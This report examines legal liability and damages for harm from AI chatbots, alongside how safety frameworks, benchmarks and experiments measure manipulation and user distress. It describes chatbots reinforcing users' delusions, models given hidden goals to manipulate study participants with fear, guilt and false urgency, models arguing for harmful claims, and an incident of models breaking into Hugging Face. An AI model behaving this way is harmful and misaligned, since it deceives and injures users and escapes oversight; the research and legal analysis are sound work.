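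Once the defect is established, judges must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Recital 47 bases this mainly on similar cases, so case reports matter more in court than in science. A user could point to dozens of people whose delusions grew while a chatbot agreed with them. The company would reply that psychosis has many causes, so it isn't typical of the defect in the way that cuts are typical of an exploding bottle.

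A further presumption, in article 10(4), may matter most for AI. It applies if the claimant faces excessive difficulty despite the disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the connection between a medicine and an illness as an example of a complex causal link. The claimant has to argue that the difficulty is excessive but doesn't have to prove it or explain how the AI system works.

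This could change the result in Germany, where a judge normally has to be practically certain that the defendant caused the injury. If "likely" means more probable than not, a German user would face roughly the standard English claimants already face. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with messages showing that the user was already seriously ill in the first week. Article 10 does not presume the damage itself, so the user must still prove the psychotic episode. No court has applied these rules yet.

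Under Article 13, a third party's act that also contributed to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the company could not pay less by blaming a friend who had encouraged the delusion.

### K.G.M. v Meta and YouTube

The best guide to how an American jury handles these issues is a case about social media. The plaintiff, K.G.M., now 20, started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. She claimed that infinite scroll and autoplay had addicted her to the apps, which then worsened her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance (Yuan, 2026, *Meta, YouTube must pay $6m in Calif. damages over youth's mental health*).

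The companies blamed other causes, including abuse at home and her father's departure when she was three. Their lawyers pointed out that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

Before the trial, the companies asked Kuhl to reject the claim for lack of evidence on causation, and she refused in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025). The evidence on general causation came from an expert, Kara Bagot, who had concluded that features such as autoplay could cause this type of harm. The evidence on specific causation included K.G.M.'s testimony that social media contributed to her anxiety and depression. Kuhl agreed with Google that the causes were "undeniably complex", but treated this as a reason to leave them to the jury. She did not require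 a relative risk above 2.

The jury considered only negligence. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the court had already thrown out the product liability claims because it regarded social media platforms as services. Some news reports said the jury had found the apps to be defective products, which it was never asked to decide. According to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, the jurors found that the company was negligent in the design or operation of the platform and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They reached the same conclusion about Meta, and found that both companies had failed to warn of the danger.

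On 25 March 2026 the jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that the votes were 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3 on the damages. A civil verdict in California requires at least nine votes.

The 70/30 split divides responsibility only between Meta and YouTube. The *Verdict Form* for damages had lines for just those two companies, and their percentages had to add up to 100. The jurors therefore gave no figure for how much of K.G.M.'s illness came from her home life, or from TikTok and Snapchat, whose owners had settled. The jurors also had to give her damages as a single sum, so nobody can tell how much was for suffering and how much for lost earnings.

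Two jurors partly explained the $6 million to reporters, saying the jury had estimated what an average person earns and considered what K.G.M. had been through and the work she can do now. Earnings are a sensible basis for compensation but an odd one for punitive damages. The award was also tiny as a punishment, since Meta's $2.1 million share of the punitive damages was about 0.001% of the $217 billion in shareholder equity that the jury had heard about.

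In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict (MLex, *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict*, 2026). She found enough evidence that Instagram's design features were "a substantial factor" in the harm. Her order is quoted in *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) by the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M. Meta and YouTube appealed in July (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026), so the approach to causation could still change.

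A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' depression, anxiety and eating disorders, produced no verdict. Snap settled on 2 November, after the other companies had settled (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026)). In April, Kuhl had allowed the companies in these cases to present evidence of other possible causes, including sexual assault (Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026)). Anyone who sues over a mental illness can expect the defence to search their past for other causes, which will deter some people with good claims.

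Chatbot claimants may find one part of the argument easier, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system. K.G.M.'s lawyers, by contrast, had to separate the effect of the apps' design from the effect of what other users had posted, since American law largely protects platforms from liability for other people's content.

### Where jurors put the blame

A jury may also decide that the victim is partly at fault, which in most American states reduces the award. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) tested how people divide fault when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four short cases, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted data. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it, and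 the AI system.

About 36% of participants gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide 100% of the fault again without it. If people thought of the system as the company's responsibility, its share should have gone to the company. But in 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, participants gave some of its share to the victim or the user.

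Part of that is rescaling, since removing one party raises the others' percentages. But in 26 of 95 responses (27%), the victim or the user received more than rescaling could explain. One participant first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%.

In the hospital case the victim and the user are the same person, so both shifts would reduce the award. Some states also bar victims from recovering anything once their share of the fault reaches 50%, and a few bar anyone who was at fault at all. Nguyen and colleagues found that few people adjusted their findings to avoid such rules. Of 258 responses from people who had learned about a threshold rule, ten crossed the threshold, compared with three of 131 in the control group. One participant lowered a victim's share from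 50% to 49% and gave almost the same reasons as before.

The study is small, and its participants did not deliberate together, see evidence or hear from lawyers, any of which could change the results. None of its cases involved mental illness. The study still suggests that a claimant's lawyer should explain early that the company is responsible for what its system does. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a victim should be able to collect the full award from any careless company or user. This would help if the user had no money, but not if the jury had shifted the blame to the victim.

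### The hospital case, head by head

Lawyers call each category of loss a head of damage. In the hospital case, these include care costs and lost earnings. Suppose the judge also values the suffering at 10,000 euros, and doctors see a 20% chance of a relapse that would cost 15,000 euros. Suppose the company also persuades the judge that there was a 30% chance the same episode would have happened without the chatbot.

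| Head | Main evidence | Full value (euros) | After the 30% reduction (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Hospital and therapy bills | 8,000 | 5,600 |
| Lost earnings | Payslips, usually after tax | 12,000 | 8,400 |
| Suffering | Psychiatrist's report, awards in similar cases | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Risk of relapse | Psychiatrist's estimate (20% of 15,000) | 3,000 | 2,100 |
| Total | | 33,000 | 23,100 |

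The figure for suffering is the least certain. English judges start from published guidelines, whose 2024 edition suggested £7,150 to £23,270 for moderate psychiatric injury with a good prognosis. Ten thousand euros is about £8,700, near the bottom of that range. German judges compare earlier awards, and French judges divide non-material loss into several categories. If the user's sister had spent weeks caring for the user without pay, an English court could add an amount for her time.

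In English law, the user must prove that the chatbot more likely than not caused the episode. If the judge is 55% sure that it did, the user can recover damages in full, subject to the reduction for vulnerability, but at 45% the user gets nothing. A future relapse does not have to be more likely than not, because the judge multiplies its cost by its probability. The judge can also award damages now and let the user return to court if their condition seriously deteriorates.

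The judge deducts the user's share of the fault last. If the user had ignored clear warnings and the judge put their share at 10%, the award would fall from 23,100 to 20,790 euros. At 25%, it would fall to 17,325 euros. A judge might well set the share at zero, since someone in a psychotic state can hardly be blamed for believing what the chatbot told them.

An American jury could award far more. K.G.M.'s compensatory damages alone were worth about 2.6 million euros, nearly 80 times the user's 33,000 euros before any reduction. She had been unwell since childhood, and the jurors considered her working life, whereas the user in the hospital case was ill for weeks. The user could also get punitive damages only by showing something like the malice, oppression or fraud that the California jury found. German courts do not award punitive damages, and English courts do so only in a few situations,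 such as when a defendant calculated that the profit from a wrong would exceed the compensation.

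## How safety evaluations define and measure harm

A judge setting damages in the hospital case looks back at one person's illness. AI companies also assess harm before it happens, when there is nobody to compensate. A safety evaluation tests an AI model, usually before release, to help a company decide whether the model is too risky to offer to the public. The company estimates the harm the model could do to its users and everyone else, then releases it, adds safeguards or holds it back.

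In court, a claimant who can't show that a chatbot probably caused an illness loses the case, but in a safety evaluation, a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous may treat it as dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra, a conclusion that did not require evidence that the model had attacked anything.

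### Catastrophe thresholds

The largest developers publish frameworks that name the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. OpenAI has two such frameworks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still used when it tested Astra, covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI systems that can improve themselves. The first version also tracked persuasion. A model reached the critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest.

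The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes OpenAI's reason, that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. He accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but does not think this excuses OpenAI. The reason works for ordinary persuasion, such as a slightly more effective advertisement, but is weak for the old critical level, because a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests could plausibly cause thousands of deaths.

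In May 2026, OpenAI included manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), written to meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The framework's threshold is much lower. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

The requirement that the harm come from a single incident matters a great deal for chatbots. Suppose a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, each after a separate private conversation. The total is above 50, but most people would call this 60 incidents. A critic could answer that releasing the faulty model was the incident. That argument would be of little help under California's statute, which uses similar figures, because the statute counts only certain kinds of conduct, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks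 and a model evading its developer's control.

OpenAI describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It has none for manipulation, which it calls exploratory, and it argues that monitoring after release may deal with influence operations better than tests before release. This argument has some merit, since an influence operation also needs accounts, money and an audience, which a test of the model doesn't cover. But that kind of monitoring detects coordinated campaigns that have already started, and it would probably miss a chatbot that misleads its own users one at a time.

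Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "critical capability levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. The company does not attach a number to "severe".

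Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, from April 2026, introduced lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover weapons and AI systems that could undermine human control, but not manipulation. Google DeepMind calls its manipulation level exploratory. That level concerns misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a model against others, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that feeds a delusion without anyone intending it. The company says it based its choice of risk areas on early research. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found no formal method behind the choice in the previous version.

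If a model reached the level, Google DeepMind would release it only after a review found the remaining risk acceptable. It would consider, among other things, whether rival models with the same ability and weaker safeguards are already available, since another model with that ability would then add little risk. In court, a manufacturer would rarely succeed by arguing that a competitor's product was just as dangerous.

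Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) sets the highest bar for harm. It deals with "catastrophic risk", such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with what people want) in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Manipulation matters in the policy only as a warning sign, because a developer arguing that its models won't sabotage anything will probably need evidence that they don't deceive or manipulate users.

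Anthropic covers manipulation of the public in a separate compliance framework for legal requirements. Anthropic (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks this framework assesses, but the list in the framework's December 2025 announcement did not include it.

| Framework | Harm it is meant to prevent | Manipulation | Users' mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not tracked since 2025 | No threshold |
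| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Covered, without tiers | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe" harm, with no figure | One exploratory level | No threshold |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Existential threats and similar disasters | Only as a sign of misalignment | No threshold |

The companies work on mental health as part of ordinary product safety. Anthropic, for instance, studies the emotional effects of AI outside its scaling policy. This division is defensible, since a framework for catastrophes would be of little use if it covered everything. However, a product could make thousands of people ill, one by one, without crossing any threshold in the table.

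### Seven categories of harmful text

Researchers who build benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) usually start from a list of harms. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) contains 401 examples of manipulative or harmful AI answers, sorted into seven categories. Some came from real models, and experts wrote others. Each example pairs a user's request with a harmful answer and a safe one.

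The researchers then showed the harmful answers to six language models and asked whether each was safe, and which kind of harm it involved.

| Category | What it covers | Examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Unsafe instructions that risk injury | 56 | 83.6% |
| Emotional | Content that causes distress or fear | 61 | 81.9% |
| Psychological | Gaslighting, coercion or cognitive manipulation | 61 | 80.2% |
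| Societal | Misinformation that disrupts social cohesion | 48 | 77.4% |
| Legal or power | Exploiting legal systems or institutional authority | 69 | 76.1% |
| Economic | Manipulation that causes financial loss, or fraud | 50 | 73.8% |
| Autonomy | Deception or coercive persuasion that undermines a person's agency | 56 | 71.3% |

These averages are calculated from the results for the individual models. Asif and colleagues report averages up to 1.4 points higher, which don't quite match their own data, but the order is the same.

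The models were worst at recognising attacks on autonomy. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recognised 51 of 56 physical examples but only 44 of 56 autonomy examples. Asif and colleagues think such manipulation is subtle and depends on context. The difference is fairly small, though, and all six models are now old.

The categories overlap because "emotional" and "economic" describe a result, while "psychological" and "autonomy" describe a technique. A chatbot that lies to frighten someone into a bad investment could fit all four. The experts who labelled the examples agreed moderately well, scoring 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

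Asif and colleagues also convert the manipulation in a text into a single score:

score = 100 × (0.4M + 0.3I + 0.3T)

M is the combined strength of eight manipulative techniques in the text, I is the predicted effect on the worst-affected group, and T is the predicted risk over time. Half of T depends on possible effects after more than three months. If M is 0.5, I is 0.4 and T is 0.34, the score is 42. The inputs are a computer's predictions, and a panel of twelve experts chose some of the weights behind them. The score does not depend on how many people read the text.

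### Attempts to persuade

Some evaluations test whether a model will try to persuade people of something harmful when a user asks it to. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that several leading models in August 2025 almost always tried to argue for controversial or conspiratorial claims. On plainly harmful topics, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases. Among newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried on these topics, while Google's Gemini had got worse.

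Such a test is easy to repeat for every new model, and it exposes nobody to the arguments. But without human participants, it can't show whether the arguments would convince anyone.

### The Google DeepMind experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test a developer has published in detail. It tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants recruited online, of whom 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each of its nine studies covered one subject (public policy, finance or health) in one country.

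Safety evaluations of manipulation distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done by manipulation itself, because it bypasses a person's ability to reason, and it occurs whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm occurs when manipulation changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against their interests.

**What the participants did.** Everyone began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance studies, for example, people divided an imaginary 1,000 dollars or pounds between a steady fund and a risky one. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

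- In the control condition, participants read a set of information cards that favoured one side.
- In the second condition, they chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund. The researchers had told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
- In the third, they chatted with a model that had the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.

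The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again, and the researchers offered them chances to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. They could also use part of their study payment to support a campaign group, invest in their chosen strategy or try a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, as participants learned at the end.

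The researchers counted a belief as reversed if someone crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side the model or the cards were promoting. They counted it as strengthened if someone already on that side, or exactly neutral, moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80.

The finance studies report their results as odds ratios. After talking to the model with manipulative instructions, 327 people reversed their choice of fund and 175 did not, so the odds of reversal were 327 to 175, or 1.869. Among those who read the cards, 153 reversed their choice and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.543. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The shares who reversed were 65% and 35%, so a reversal was a little less than twice as common in the first group, not 3.44 times as common.

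The first figure in each cell is for the model told to manipulate, and the second is for the model with only a hidden goal. A ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards. A dagger marks differences from the cards that were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.46 / 1.39 | 1.04† / 0.73 |
| Belief reversed | 3.44 / 3.05 | 2.10 / 1.83 | 1.42 / 0.79† |
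| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.20† / 1.16† | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.07† / 1.05† |
| Gave up or risked money | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.25† / 1.25† | 1.16† / 1.02† |

The model changed opinions more than actions. In finance, 62% of people who had talked to the model when it was given manipulative instructions invested some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. In public policy, the share willing to sign a petition rose from 34% to 40%.

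The results were weak on health, where the model with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Participants found the model repetitive, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training on medical subjects made it duller to talk to. The health cards were also written as reviews by ordinary people, which may have made them unusually convincing.

Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and US results were similar much more often. A company that tests only in the US would therefore learn rather little about its Indian users.

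Akbulut and colleagues measured the process of manipulation by looking for eight cues in model responses: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, turning people against another group, making users doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. In the public policy studies, a second AI system checked every response for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of responses from the model given only a hidden goal.

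The first model used these cues more than three times as often, but in public policy it was not significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour. Some cues may have put people off. People tended to move less in the model's direction in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations with attacks on another group or doubts about the user's surroundings. These results for individual cues are only correlations, and the researchers did not adjust for testing many of them at once.

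This finding weakens one of their arguments for measuring process harm. They had hoped that cues, which a company can count before release, might predict how much influence a model would have afterwards, but on this evidence the count is a poor predictor. Their other argument still stands, since they regard manipulation as wrong in itself and a company can observe it without waiting to see who is affected.

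The count may not be very accurate either. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. On a small sample, the experts' agreement with the judge was only slightly better than chance.

The control group read cards, and no group talked to a model that was simply trying to help. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that part of the large effect in finance may come from participants learning something, because a conversation lets people ask what a fund holds. For this reason they call their measure "persuasive" efficacy. They also did not measure whether the new belief was worse for the person, although their definition of outcome harm requires it to be. Someone who moved money to the steady fund may well have made a better choice.

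Akbulut and colleagues deliberately avoided causing serious harm, because inflicting it on people in an experiment would be indefensible. Participants who invested their one-dollar bonus believed they could lose at most 50 cents. The researchers also studied small effects because some of the harms that worry them are not significant for the individual, and because small harms to many people may add up to a large harm to society.

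There is a wide gap between these experiments and Google DeepMind's own threshold. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers harmful manipulation as an area of severe risk, and the company judged that the model had not reached the critical level. An odds ratio of 4.76 for choosing between invented funds doesn't show whether a model could cause severe harm, so someone has to judge that separately, using other kinds of evidence. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the research as a way to understand manipulation better and build more targeted safeguards.

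Other developers have begun to report on harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on it, alongside sections on weapons and cybersecurity.

### Distress among real users

Once a product is in use, a company can look for harm in its own records. OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of possible psychosis and mania among ChatGPT users was one of three such figures. The company had worked with clinicians to describe the signs of serious distress in a conversation, then searched for them automatically. The last column again assumes 800 million weekly users.

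| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people will be counted in more than one row. OpenAI warned that because these conversations are rare, small differences in method can change the figures considerably. Suppose a detector caught every user with signs of psychosis but wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others. It would flag about 400,000 people by mistake, so if it reported 560,000 in total, only about 160,000 would have shown the signs.

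The third row is the hardest to interpret because attachment isn't an illness and some users may be glad of it. OpenAI was concerned about people who seemed to rely on ChatGPT at the expense of other relationships, their wellbeing or their obligations. A count of conversations can suggest this but can't confirm it, because the neglect happens outside the conversations. The trial that OpenAI and MIT ran earlier that year came closer to measuring this by asking participants about their loneliness and social life.

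OpenAI also tested how well its models respond, using more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject. Clinicians helped to define a good answer. An updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of the conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, compared with 27% for the previous version. For emotional reliance the figure rose from 50% to 97%, and for suicide and self-harm from 77% to 91%. OpenAI said it would add the tests for emotional reliance and for emergencies other than suicide to its standard checks on new models.

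These percentages measure the quality of the answers, not how many users got better or worse. The clinicians who rated the answers agreed with each other between 71% and 77% of the time, so a score above 90% reflects one standard for a good answer, which some professionals would have set differently.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it by having one AI system play a user with delusions while another scores how far the model encourages those false beliefs. In January 2026, researchers including Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic published a study of about 1.5 million real conversations from one week on Claude.ai. They found that about one in 1,300 could seriously distort the user's view of reality, for example because the chatbot confirmed a far-fetched theory. About one in 2,100 could seriously distort the user's values, and about one in 6,000 could lead the user to act against their own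 values.

Anthropic's figure of one in 1,300 (0.077%) can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.07%, although the two are close. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, whereas Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot behaved in a potentially harmful way. Anthropic's researchers measured the potential for harm because they could rarely see what happened next. Users tended to rate these conversations higher than others, which is a reason to be careful with user satisfaction as a measure of safety.

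### Definitions in the EU's AI Act and code of practice

EU rules on AI set thresholds for harm that fall between the catastrophes companies test for and the shifts of opinion experiments measure. Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The technique must also materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

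The EU AI Act doesn't define "significant harm". One of its recitals mentions sufficiently important effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, including harm that builds up over time. The company need not have intended the harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that article 5 defines manipulation mainly by its results, so most of what they count as process harm would be lawful under it. Fines go to the public purse, as with the state lawsuits against OpenAI. They can reach 35 million euros or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

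A "serious incident", in article 3, is something that has already happened. The term covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough to meet the definition, compared with more than 50 in OpenAI's framework. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and of the most powerful general-purpose models must report events that meet it. A small company's companion app may therefore fall outside this duty.

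The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Every signatory must assess four risks: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, built its example of a compliant framework around the same four. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the code, and xAI has signed its chapter on safety. The code probably explains why manipulation now appears in compliance documents even where a company's own policy leaves it out.

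The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Unlike article 5, this definition covers beliefs as well as behaviour and doesn't require proof of significant harm to any individual. But it is narrower in that it doesn't cover a chatbot that misleads one ordinary user. The code lists public mental health among the other risks that signatories should consider.

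Signatories must also report serious incidents, within ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health, which the code expressly says includes mental health. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a hospital that treats a psychotic patient has little reason to tell the company.

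## Matching evaluation results to legal damage

A regulator, a journalist or a lawyer for injured users may wonder whether a safety evaluation shows damage that a court would recognise. Lawyers work through such questions in stages. For *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), Mansi, Kim and colleagues asked eight American lawyers to write memos on invented cases involving doctors' use of AI tools. In one, a translation tool had failed to remove a patient's health details before sending a message to an outside company's language model. The lawyers first looked for harms that existing law recognises, then for the facts needed to prove them, and each answer determined what they had to ask next.

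For an evaluation result, the questions can run in this order:

1. What event did the evaluators measure?
2. Which person or company did it affect?
3. Which protected interest of theirs did it injure?
4. Is the setback serious enough for the rule that applies?
5. Did the event probably cause the setback?

A result that passes all five shows damage and its cause. The claimant must still prove fault or a defect, depending on the claim.

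Results from dangerous capability tests usually don't establish legal damage because no harmful event has occurred. For example, when OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it was describing what the model might be able to do.

Benchmarks often record events that nobody suffers from. Six language models classified the harmful answers in DarkPatterns-LLM, and Asif and colleagues acknowledge that they used simulated scenarios and expert labels instead of data on real harm.

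The Google DeepMind experiments affected people's choices, and 327 participants switched funds after talking to a model told to manipulate them. But a preference between two invented funds is not a legally protected interest. Counting manipulative cues does not establish damage either, because the count measures attempts to manipulate rather than their effects. Someone whose lies deceive nobody may have committed a crime, but cannot be sued for deceit.

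Figures on real users come close to showing legal damage but do not establish it. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and health is a protected interest everywhere. But these signs are not diagnoses, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that some flags will be false positives.

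Reports of actual incidents, some of which happened during evaluations, come closest to showing damage. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, there was an event, a victim and a clear cause. It remained unclear whether the clean-up costs resulted from damage to Hugging Face's property and whether anyone was at fault.

Testers rarely have a claim, because they set out to make the system misbehave. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the case about the optician's newsletter, the CJEU held that people cannot recover for losing control of data they handed over to create a claim, because their own decision caused the loss. A judge would probably take the same view of a tester who deliberately provoked a chatbot into cruel replies and then claimed for distress.

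### The four cases under each regime

According to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026, so the answers below are mostly predictions. The last column applies the wording of older treaties because no liability treaty covers AI.

| Case | Tort | Data protection law (GDPR) | EU product directive of 2024 | Treaties |
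|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Yes in England, Germany and probably Canada, because psychosis is an illness; depends in the US | Depends: a breach of the data rules must have caused the illness | Yes: medically recognised injury | Depends: US courts exclude it from "bodily injury", EU courts do not |
| Savings | Depends: pure economic loss needs an exception or an open clause | No: the false answer did not involve the user's personal data | No: pure economic loss | Depends: the oil pollution treaty covers some financial loss, the air treaty's article on passenger injuries none |
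| Deleted files | Depends: German courts often accept it, English law is unsettled | Depends: the company must have been responsible for keeping the files safe | Yes for the photos, no for the client database | Depends: whether data count as property |
| Changed opinion | No in England; possibly in Israel | Depends: the company must have misused the user's data, and the user must prove the effect | No: not a listed type of damage | No: no injury to health or property, and the AI convention gives no claim against the company |

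Several of these answers depend on facts that a safety test would not normally record. Suppose an evaluation finds that an agent wrongly deletes files in three of every 1,000 tasks. Under the EU directive, the answer depends on whether those files were holiday photos or invoices. In English and German tort law, it may depend on whether they were on the user's own disk or in a cloud account. To estimate legal damage, an evaluator would have to record what each file was for, where it was stored and whether there was a backup, although none of this affects the agent's reliability.

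### The seven categories and their nearest heads of damage

The categories in DarkPatterns-LLM describe harmful text, so a claimant always needs something more, and the last column gives the main missing piece.

| Category | Nearest head of damage | What a claimant would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Personal injury | Someone who followed the instructions and was hurt |
| Psychological | Psychiatric illness | A diagnosis, in most countries |
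| Emotional | Distress | A rule that covers distress alone, such as article 82 of the GDPR |
| Economic | Financial loss | Deceit, careless advice, a contract or an open clause |
| Legal or power | Financial loss, or loss of freedom | A concrete result, such as a wrongful eviction or arrest |
| Autonomy | Loss of autonomy (Israel); none in England | Strong feelings about the deception, or a further loss |
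| Societal | None | An individual victim, or a state that sues |

"Legal" here refers to how the harm is caused, such as by a chatbot posing as a court official, and does not imply that the law recognises the harm.

Emotional harm is hard to match to a legal category of damage. Article 82 covers distress only if it comes from a breach of data rules. If a companion app isolates its user and leaves them anxious, Knox and colleagues see only one viable tort claim in the United States, for outrageous conduct that knowingly ignores an obvious risk of severe emotional harm. That is probably too pessimistic, because section 47 of the Restatement also allows some negligence claims. They are more convincing on financial loss, pointing out that gamblers rarely succeed in suing casinos for exploiting an addiction.

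Because the categories overlap, one answer can belong in several rows, but a judge would start from the loss. If a chatbot posing as a tax inspector frightened a pensioner into transferring 2,000 euros, the judge would first consider the 2,000 euros, then whether the rules on deceit allow compensation for the fright.

### 150 ill users and no winning claim

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and the company's software flags 1,500 of them (0.15%) for possible mental distress. OpenAI reported that rate for suicidal planning, but all the other figures here are assumed. Doctors diagnose the same mental illness in 150 of the flagged users, and no other user has it. Among a million similar people who don't use the chatbot, 100 have the illness, so the relative risk is 1.5.

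About 50 of the 150 illnesses are therefore due to the product, but the probability that it caused any particular illness is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%. An English or American judge who had only these statistics would reject all 150 claims. If each illness were valued at 33,000 euros, the full value in the hospital case, the product would have caused 1.65 million euros of harm and the company would pay nothing.

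The number of people the product made ill is much more certain than whether it made any particular claimant ill. If each of 150 claimants has an independent one-in-three chance of having been made ill by the product, the total will be between 39 and 61 about 95% of the time. A judge who trusted the relative risk could be almost certain that the company had made dozens of people ill without being able to name one of them.

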